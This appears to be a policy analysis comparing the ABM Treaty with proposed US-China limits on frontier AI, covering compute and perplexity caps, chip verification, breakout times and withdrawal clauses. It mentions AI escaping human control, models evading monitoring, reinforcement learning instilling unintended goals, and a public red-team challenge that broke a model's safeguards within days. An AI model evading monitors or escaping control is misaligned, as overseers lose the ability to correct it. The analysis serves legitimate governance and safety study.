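The ban's limit would be lower than the compute used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train R1, four times the limit. They chose a low number because a limit set too high could be disastrous, and because better methods keep making models more capable for the same amount of compute. For this second reason, Miotti's draft would have the parties review its limits every year, with the expectation that they will be lowered.

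Scher and colleagues would also put any group of more than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and perhaps half that in practice, so 16 would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. But they would reach 10²² in about two weeks, so the rules on smaller runs would depend on people obeying them.

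In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill. Critics think the precursor list is so broad that it would cover AI already on sale, as the title of Reason's article suggests.

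Terminology is also a problem. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the whole technology "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi agreed to do the same. But the Chinese government's version of their September agreement still uses "AI" where the White House's uses "SI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two presidents discussed superintelligence again in November but did not define it. At present, an American promise to limit "super intelligence" could refer to anything from a chatbot to a system more intelligent than all of humanity.

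### Whether both sides would rather do without

Suppose two countries could each build a new capability. Whether both would be better off without it depends on what they expect it to do. The table shows how much one of the countries values each outcome. The numbers are invented, and the outcome in which neither country builds the capability is set to 0.

| Who builds it | It gives an advantage but not victory | The first to build it wins outright | The first wins, but may lose control of it |
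|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | −10 | 40 | −64 |
| Only this country | 20 | 100 | −10 |
| Only the rival | −40 | −100 | −190 |

If the capability gives a country only an advantage over the other, both would prefer that neither had it than that both did. But each does better by building it, whatever the other does, so they need an agreement and a way to check that the other is complying. People who accepted McNamara's reasoning saw missile defence this way.

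In the second set of numbers, winning the race is worth 100 and losing it −100. This country thinks it has a 70% chance of coming first, which makes the race worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, so it would rather race than have both sides hold back. If the rival agrees about the odds, it values the race at −40 and wants a ban. But both countries may think they are ahead, in which case neither wants a ban.

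In the last case, whoever builds the capability first has a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would mean a loss of 1,000 for each country, ten times as bad as defeat. The race is now worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −64, even to the leader. Building the capability alone is worth −10, which is worse than leaving it unbuilt, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat. But a country that thinks its rival is building will still race, because −64 is better than the −190 it would get by holding back.

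According to Scher and colleagues, the 10% is close to a common estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. With these payoffs, the leader prefers a race if the chance of losing control is below about 4%. Between 4% and 9%, it prefers an agreement but would gain by breaking it. Above 9%, it would not want to break the agreement. Most people would consider extinction far more than ten times as bad as losing to a rival, which would lower these thresholds. Even so, two governments could reasonably disagree about whether to restrain AI, given similar evidence.

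The same reasoning applies to automated AI research if it is a direct route to superintelligence, which it may not be. If Mazarr is right that AI will translate into military power slowly and in many small steps, the first set of numbers fits better than the other two.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing to resume the talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Former American officials argued in July that such talks would give Washington a better view of China's progress and weaknesses, which is a reason to talk even if neither side intends to give anything up. China's commerce ministry said the first new dialogue took place in September, during trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue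 on AI*, 2026).

When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. They nonetheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

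The White House did not say what would count as an incident. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Moscow and Washington set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before the ABM Treaty, so a channel like this can exist long before any limits, or without them.

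The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China wants the United Nations to play the central role, though a foreign ministry spokesman said it was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to a Xinhua report of 28 September. Trump again opposed global regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the same day that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt.

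A day later, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave a more specific account. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, mentions only Xi's general call to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither side has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

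Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Bessent had said before Shenzhen that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before their release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Shared testing methods could eventually help the two governments agree on limits. So far they have not agreed to forgo any form of automated AI research, and neither has proposed a ban on superintelligence to the other.

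These positions roughly match the incentives in a race won by whoever finishes first. China, which is behind, says it is open to boundaries, and the United States, which is ahead, resists them. But China risks little by saying this while the United States refuses, and it is still building AI as fast as it can. It also objects to American controls on chip sales, so it would probably want any agreement to relax them.

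### The case for forgoing nothing

Bessent argues that a technological lead is America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says are already being used in cyberattacks. Hackers will not wait for a treaty, so a country needs good AI to find weaknesses in its own software before they do. This is a strong argument against stopping at the current level, and Amodei's plan would leave room for this defensive work. The case for building superintelligence is weaker, because a lead protects a country only as long as the country controls the AI it has built.

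Restraint would also require large sacrifices. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers over research. The agreement would also have to bind other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a joint pause without global enforcement would give the next country a chance to catch up in perhaps two years. People who think the danger is remote or manageable can fairly object that countries would be accepting certain losses for an uncertain benefit.

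Some of these objections would weaken if the two countries began with a smaller commitment, such as a shared waiting period before companies use new models in research. If that failed, each side would lose a few months. A waiting period would not satisfy those who expect superintelligence to be fatal, since a company could continue once the wait ended.

The United States is also trying to make China forgo advanced AI without giving up its own. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, American officials can hope that only the United States will build the most powerful AI, an outcome worth 100 in the winner-takes-all race. They would then have little reason to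 prefer mutual restraint unless they thought they might lose control of the AI.

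## 2025 to 2026: measuring, verifying and leaving an AI agreement

If Washington and Beijing wanted to limit AI, they would need a quantity to measure. The negotiators of 1972 used radar potential as a proxy for the ability to run a missile defence, and their limit of three million watt-square metres lasted as long as the treaty. Most proposals for AI would use training compute in the same way, but it is a worse proxy.

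### Why a compute limit loosens by itself

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the calculations each does per second and by the length of the training run. Outsiders can estimate the number of chips from a building's size and electricity supply, but they cannot see how long a run lasts. A radar has the same potential whether or not anyone switches it on, while a data centre does no training until its owners start a run.

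The larger problem is that developers keep getting more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ calculations, a quarter of what they estimate DeepSeek used for R1. If better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a legal model could match R1 after about 15 months. After four years, it could match a model that would have needed 81 times the limit at the start. Radar software improves too, but a radar still has to detect a faint echo in noise, and the strength of the echo depends on power, which the ABM Treaty limited.

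Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects AI to keep improving under a compute limit, even one set below what developers commonly use. Governments could lower the limit every year, or ban the research that makes training more efficient, as Scher and colleagues propose. But a research ban would be hard to verify, because coming up with a better algorithm doesn't require a building that satellites can photograph. Finke thinks it should be possible to limit dangerous abilities directly, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without help or carry out advanced cyberattacks. But nobody has yet defined such abilities well enough to stop companies from getting around the definition.

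### Measuring the model instead

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested limiting perplexity, which depends on the model rather than on the chips that trained it. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. If *p* is always one half, the log-perplexity is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as though the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. If *p* is always one quarter, they are 1.39 and 4.

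In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers agree not to pass a certain log-perplexity score until they can do something specific to understand or monitor their models better. Pachocki's example, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, and published OpenAI's own scores although they would help its competitors.

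Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could relax as safety methods improve. They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

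Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If developers find a more efficient way to pretrain a model, its perplexity falls even if its training compute does not rise. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, finds that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. To the extent that better methods caused the acceleration, a compute limit would have missed it.

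Pretraining is only the first stage of training. In the second, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published Anthropic's scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

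Most importantly, a limit on loss misses what a model learns in the second stage of training. Kaplan's evidence appears in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means roughly "Anthropic responds to the idea of AI speed limits". OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

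Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Developers who had agreed in 2023 to go no lower than GPT-4's perplexity could therefore have made nearly all the progress of those years without breaking the agreement.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much such a limit would slow AI progress, using 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 points a year on a standard index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. A limit on perplexity would have cut the pace roughly in half. The real effect might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would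 put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would get around the limit. Companies could make a model's score worse without making the model weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives no probability to words containing that letter, but it could be brilliant in every other way. Kaplan also fears that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to give a model goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

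Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 0.9, the model that treats the word as a single token scores 0.9 per token and the model that splits it into two scores 0.45. Ivanov avoided this problem by adjusting for how each model divides text. The testers would also need text that none of the models had seen in training. OpenAI used its own private code, which it would be unlikely to share with a Chinese laboratory.

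In 1972 engineers knew roughly what a radar with a potential of three million could do, because the limit matched a radar the Americans were building. Nobody knows as well what a model with a given perplexity can do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found MIRI, as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Kaplan would also measure a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measurements are closer to what people fear, but inspectors would need access to the model to make them, and a government could show them a weaker model.

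### What outsiders can count

Chips are easier to check than models because they are expensive and only a few companies can make the best ones. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory and looking for existing ones using sales records, compulsory reporting, spying and electricity use. Inspectors could demand to visit suspicious sites, and employees could report violations. The United States and China could each check compliance independently, so neither would have to trust the other or an international agency.

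How well this works depends on the limit. The table shows what a country would need to finish a secret training run in six months, assuming each H100 chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, costs about $31,000 and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Training compute | H100 chips | Cost of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 130 | $4 million | 0.2 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 1,300 | $40 million | 2 megawatts |
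| 10²⁶ | 13,000 | $400 million | 18 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 130,000 | $4 billion | 180 megawatts |

A 180-megawatt site needs its own substation and extensive cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph, but a 0.2-megawatt site could be mistaken for a supermarket. Frontier AI needs thousands of chips, which is why Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical, but the limit they propose is far below the frontier. Eight groups of 16 chips, each small enough to be kept outside a monitored building, could together perform 10²⁴ calculations in six months, and 80 groups could perform ten times as many. Linking the groups over the internet would slow the work and break the agreement, but there would be little for satellites to photograph.

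Negotiators would therefore face a trade-off that hardly arose in 1972. A lower limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but it also makes cheating easier to hide. Improvements in chips and algorithms make this trade-off worse every year, which is one reason Scher and colleagues warn that their plan would be less effective if governments waited.

Inspectors are also less likely to detect a secret project that finishes quickly. Suppose there are five independent ways to discover one, such as electricity records or a talkative employee, and each has an invented 30% chance of working in any given year. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, in a year and 97% in two years, but only 59% in six months. Real methods tend to fail together, because a project small enough to escape the satellites probably has few employees too. Still, methods that would almost certainly expose a radar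 under construction could easily miss a training run.

A 59% risk might still deter a government that valued its reputation and expected only a modest advantage from cheating, but one that thought it could gain world dominance might well take the risk.

### One building, two uses

Verification requires knowing how chips are used as well as where they are, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. Scher and colleagues would ban large new training runs but allow inference, the use of existing models. Soviet officials could call the Krasnoyarsk radar a satellite tracker because its purpose was not visible from space, and a government could similarly call a data centre used for banned training a chatbot service.

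Inspectors inside the building would have better clues. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data with one another, while chips that serve a chatbot mostly exchange data with users outside. Perplexity doesn't measure reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, and this stage is also harder to distinguish from permitted work. During it, the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, and each attempt is ordinary inference. The periods of training in between are comparatively brief.

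Automated AI research is even harder to detect. If a country ran 10,000 copies of a legal model and told them to design its successor, all the computing would be inference. Inspectors would have to read the copies' work to find out what they were doing, and that work would probably include trade secrets and perhaps military secrets.

The negotiators of 1972 had more success with rules about where equipment could go than with rules about what it was for. The 16-chip rule proposed by Scher and colleagues resembles the rules about location. It applies whatever the owner intends to do with the chips, so if inspectors find 500 of them in an unmonitored warehouse, they can establish a violation without proving a motive. The rule puts chips where inspectors can monitor them, but it does not define which work inspectors should allow.

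Scher and colleagues hope to build tamper-resistant devices into the chips to report how people use them. Until these devices exist, inspectors would need continual physical access, which neither side had to grant under the ABM Treaty.

### From years to weeks

The table compares how long a country would need to break out openly. The first row is an estimate for the unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk. Finke takes the two data-centre construction times from the research group Epoch AI.

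| Step towards breakout | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Build one large radar deep inside the country | 7 or 8 years |
| Build a data centre that uses a gigawatt (fastest plan) | 12 months |
| Build a frontier data centre (fastest so far) | about 4 months |
| Train a model at 100 times the limit on 100,000 H100s already in place | about 3 weeks |

The last row is the most worrying, because a country that had kept its data centres for legal inference could expel the inspectors and start training the next day without building anything. A government that broke out of the ABM Treaty would have needed years to build its missile defences.

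A short breakout time is less dangerous if the other side can respond as quickly. A country with its own idle data centres could restart training within days of learning that its rival had done so. Expelling inspectors would give the other side an unmistakable warning, which may be the best argument for having them. The warning would be less useful to a country that had fewer chips or was already behind. Even a few weeks' head start might matter if the agreement had kept both sides just below the point at which AI can automate research.

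Governments could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, as Barnett and Scher suggest, but people would lose the use of existing AI. Finke mentions a less drastic idea, in which each country would hold keys to the others' AI chips and could stop them by withholding its key. A government that wanted to break out would have to defeat the locks or replace the chips. But each government would also be giving its rivals the power to switch off much of its economy. To be safe, Finke assumes that no such system exists.

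### How an agreement would end

Finke reviewed eight international agreements, including the ABM Treaty, and found that none has a test for whether its restrictions have achieved their purpose. Their exit clauses are mainly for countries that want to leave early. Such a test matters more for AI, because many people would accept limits only until developers learn to build advanced AI safely.

Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the compute limit. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes human control. The member countries would then vote on the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the arrangement for two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments agreed to study the problem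 before they agreed on what to cut. Unlike the convention, Finke's agreement would impose limits from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

Putting off the conditions makes sense because nobody knows how to write them yet. Finke describes a developer that tried to show its AI could withstand attempts to get harmful answers out of it. After about 3,000 hours, none of the testers had found a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If governments had made the first result the condition for raising a limit, they would have raised it too early. Counting AI accidents would be no better, because a lack of accidents with today's models proves little about stronger ones, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could arrange an accident.

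The history of arms control suggests that the five-year deadline may be hard to meet. The Interim Agreement on missiles also ran for five years, but its intended successor, SALT II, took about seven years to negotiate. Finke's two-year extension would barely have been enough, and the Senate never approved the treaty.

The ABM Treaty continued unless one side ended it, which helped it survive under Reagan, who disliked it. Under Finke's rules, it would have ended in 1977, or in 1979 with the extension, unless the two governments had agreed on new terms. Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date would also give companies a reason to stockpile chips and lobby against renewal. But governments unsure about AI may find five years much easier to accept than an unlimited commitment. An agreement that continued by default but included a right to withdraw could give them some of the same reassurance.

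Finke does include such a right, again for "extraordinary events", with four months' notice. Other treaties vary widely:

| Agreement | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months |
| ABM Treaty (1972), START I (1991) | 6 months |
| **Finke's AI agreement** | **4 months** |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months |

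(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

The four-month notice period comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The members need to be free to train larger models before it catches up, and the fastest construction so far took about four months. But four months is short enough only if a member detects the project and gives notice on the first day. If that takes two months, the outsider has a two-month head start. The scenario therefore supports a notice period of at most four months.

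The other members, by contrast, want as much warning as possible before one of them leaves. The ABM Treaty's notice period was only two months longer, but Russia had much more warning than that. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and put its first interceptors into silos in 2004, more than two years later. Under Finke's agreement, a country could spend the four-month notice period buying chips and preparing data, leave, and finish training a model at 100 times the limit about three weeks later. Its rivals would have less than five months' warning.

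They could use the same four months to prepare, which might be enough if they were equally advanced. But Finke, like Pimpale, assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, so four months would not be long enough for China to catch up. Russia could take the American withdrawal calmly in 2001 because it already had thousands of warheads that no planned defence could stop. A country that was behind in AI might have no equivalent and would have more reason to do something drastic before the notice period ended.

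Notice periods sometimes give diplomats time to change a government's mind. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but after talks with the United States it suspended its withdrawal just before the notice period ended. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and many countries still do not accept that it has legally left.

Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, partly because of the disputes over how the United States and North Korea used their withdrawal rights. A narrower right might be better, since the ABM Treaty's vague wording let the United States cite long-standing trends when it left. The drafters of an AI agreement could write Finke's scenario into the exit clause by letting a member leave only after showing that an outsider had acquired a stated number of chips.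 A government determined to leave would still leave, but it would have to break the agreement openly.

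## Where AI differs from missile defence as an object of restraint

Many critics reject comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons altogether, and their objections would also count against using the ABM Treaty as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the usual objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. AI is software, which is hard to detect. Companies lead its development, it changes quickly and unpredictably, and people disagree about how dangerous it is.

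Hatz answers that most of these works do not try to copy nuclear institutions. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, or treat past failures as warnings, and neither use requires AI to resemble a nuclear weapon. Some draw lessons from the differences. Researchers who considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, concluded that its methods would work badly on software and that governments should control chips instead. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but Hatz selected works that already used nuclear history to make recommendations, so the review cannot show how many researchers found the comparison useless. Using a treaty as a model for AI also requires a closer resemblance than borrowing concepts does.

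Fujimoto and Benz use nuclear arms control as their main guide because the stakes are similar and it is the longest record of hostile superpowers building agreements they could verify. They concede that those agreements relied on physical measurements that experts could check independently, and that no comparable measurements exist for predicting whether an AI system will do harm.

Two theories from political science help show which differences between AI and missile defence matter, because they try to explain why governments have limited some weapons and not others.

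### What inspectors would learn

Arms races are expensive and often leave neither side safer, yet rivals seldom agree to avoid them. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a country could remove this fear by letting inspectors look everywhere, but that countries refuse because inspectors who can prove that a base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it. A workable agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that it helps an attacker.

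How much openness is enough depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Suppose a country that cheats has a probability λ of finishing its new weapon before the next check. If it has not finished, the other side catches it with probability τ. Either way the agreement ends, and the cheat loses *S*, the benefit it was getting from the agreement. Leaving aside the lower value that Coe and Vaynman give to future benefits, the country will comply if

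[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

where *G* is the advantage the weapon would bring and *k* is the cost of trying to build it. The table uses invented values, with *S* = 10 and *k* = 1.

| The banned weapon | λ | *G* | Chance of detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to build, hardly useful | 10% | 5 | None |
| Slow to build, useful | 10% | 50 | 33% |
| Slow to build, decisive | 10% | 100 | 89% |
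| Quick to build, useful | 20% | 50 | 88% |
| Quick to build, decisive | 20% | 100 | Even 100% is too low |

In the last row, a country gains by cheating even if detection is certain. Coe and Vaynman avoid such cases by assuming that a country can make only modest progress before its rival reacts. That assumption was safe for large radars but is less safe for training runs that might take only weeks.

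Inspectors are unnecessary if satellites or spies can detect cheating well enough. Satellites were enough for large radars, and spies were enough for the battleships that the great powers limited in the 1920s, because battleships took years to build in open shipyards. The same powers failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. British leaders resisted inspections partly because they would have shown France how few weapons Britain had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

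Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Inspections thorough enough to prove that Iraq had disarmed would also have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

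Governments can sometimes verify a ban without exposing secrets about permitted technology. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a missile that the Soviets made in the same factory as a permitted one. American engineers designed a sensor that could identify the banned missile as it left the factory without revealing the technical details of the permitted one.

### Telling military uses from civilian ones

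In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and businesses use it. An agreement needs closer monitoring when the uses look alike, but close monitoring exposes many unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. A technology with both problems falls into what they call the "dead zone" for arms control.

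Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 military technologies on how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones and how widely each technology is used. A uranium enrichment plant looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, but nuclear technology has few uses, so many governments admit inspectors, who learn little about the rest of the country's forces. Ships have many military and commercial uses, but a battleship does not look like a freighter, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s did not use inspectors. Technologies in the "dead zone" are widely used, and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. These are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe found only one arms control agreement on any of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it had serious verification problems.

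The American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons are an example of the dead zone. Negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons. The Soviets wanted to include the Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. The Americans insisted the Shuttle was harmless but struggled to find a way to prove it, and they feared that inspections would reveal secrets about their other spacecraft.

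Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the dead zone, but their evidence is too weak to show that the obstacles to controlling it are "insurmountable", as they claim. The zone contains only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe already knew which technologies governments had limited when they scored them. They also left semiconductors and high-performance computers out of the study because these are not weapons in themselves. In an appendix, they give both the same scores as the dead-zone technologies, but accept that governments may have left them alone because there was little to gain from limiting them. AI resembles these excluded technologies at least as much as it resembles a drone.

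Technologies can also move into or out of the dead zone. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 partly because Soviet ICBMs and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the ICBMs were in silos and the space rockets were not, and the Americans stopped demanding inspections. Hickey, whose work Hatz reviews, suggests deliberately making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart.

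### Three cases compared

The next table applies both theories to missile defence and to two AI capabilities that governments might forgo. Vaynman and Volpe scored missile defence, but the AI entries are inferences from the theories.

| | Missile-defence radars | AI that can order a nuclear launch | Training frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect cheating without inspections? | Usually, with satellites | No | Only if the project is very large |
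| What else might inspectors learn? | How to defeat the defence | How to prevent retaliation | Trade secrets and other military work |
| Prediction from Coe and Vaynman | Agreement without inspectors | No verified agreement | Agreement only if inspections can protect secrets |
| Are military uses easy to tell from civilian ones? | Yes | No, the software is similar | No |
| Is the technology in wide use? | Yes | No | Yes |
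| Prediction from Vaynman and Volpe | Agreement with few or no inspections | Agreement with narrow inspections | No agreement |

Both theories fit the radars, but Vaynman and Volpe oversimplify the case. They say that the "short debate" over the Krasnoyarsk radar had nothing to do with doubts about its military nature. But the Soviets spent six years claiming that it was for tracking satellites, a use the treaty allowed. The negotiators had to separate permitted radars from banned ones, and a score for how easily military uses can be told from civilian ones does not measure how hard that is.

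The theories differ on nuclear launch. Vaynman and Volpe consider inspections of a technology with few uses fairly safe, because inspectors learn little about anything else. But inspections of nuclear launch would reveal information about the country's ability to retaliate, which is the secret it most needs to keep. Coe and Vaynman's prediction is therefore more believable.

Biden and Xi nonetheless affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, with no means of checking compliance. Their statement resembles the first row of the invented values, where the weapon has little value and neither side needs to detect cheating. Coe and Vaynman set such cases aside as uninteresting because neither country would build the weapon anyway. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the two governments could give up something they wanted.

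For frontier training, the pessimistic prediction applies best to a ban on military AI alone. A limit on all large training runs would not require anyone to tell military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option between the wars, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles. This would have been much easier to check than a limit on tanks, but it would have meant giving up cars and lorries. Proposals to cap training compute follow the same reasoning, and they would likewise restrict civilian AI.

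### Differences that change the design

Unlike an interceptor, which had one purpose, AI has many, so a ban on AI as such would not work. A treaty can restrict something narrower, such as large training runs, but violators could then more easily disguise prohibited work as a permitted use.

Private ownership is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because governments can bind companies by law. Eoin McNamara's *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that governments tightly control nuclear weapons but have less control over AI companies, whose profits may conflict with safety. The chemical industry, which makes many civilian products, pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets during talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but governments still concluded the convention.

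McNamara's point about expertise is harder to answer. Outside scientists helped turn senators against the Safeguard system in 1969. AI experts have closer commercial ties than nuclear scientists did, so a legislature may find it harder to get independent advice.

In 1972 only two countries could build a nationwide missile defence. Knowledge of AI spreads more easily. Some developers publish models that anyone can download, and a rival can copy part of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Secrecy may not slow the spread much. Hatz reports that Ord found Soviet spies had penetrated even the Manhattan Project, and that Ord expects AI secrets to leak at a similar rate.

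Copying today's best model does not give a country the chips to train a better one. The United States and China could therefore start with an agreement between themselves, provided they brought in other countries soon. Missiles in third countries helped to end the ABM Treaty after 30 years, whereas Scher and colleagues think another country might catch up about two years into a joint AI pause.

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whom Fujimoto and Benz cite, add that nuclear weapons developed over decades, whereas AI may change a good deal while diplomats are still talking. The ABM Treaty took two and a half years to negotiate. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a compute limit proposed at the start of such talks would, by the end, allow models as capable as those that had needed about 16 times as much compute at the start. Negotiators could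 agree early on a rough limit and a procedure for lowering it, such as the yearly reviews in Miotti's draft.

### Differences that could defeat the model

Missile defence was expensive and worked badly, so the United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by limiting it in 1972. AI works, and companies make money from it. Governments have sometimes given up weapons that worked, as these two did in 1987 when they banned intermediate-range missiles they had already deployed. But those missiles had no commercial use, while each step towards superintelligence is likely to produce a more useful product than the last.

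Congress held back American missile defences largely by refusing to pay for them, but private investors fund much of AI, so a sceptical legislature cannot restrain it merely by withholding funding. It would have to pass a law against something that many voters use and many companies sell. Governments would probably do that only if they were much more frightened of AI than they were of missile defence.

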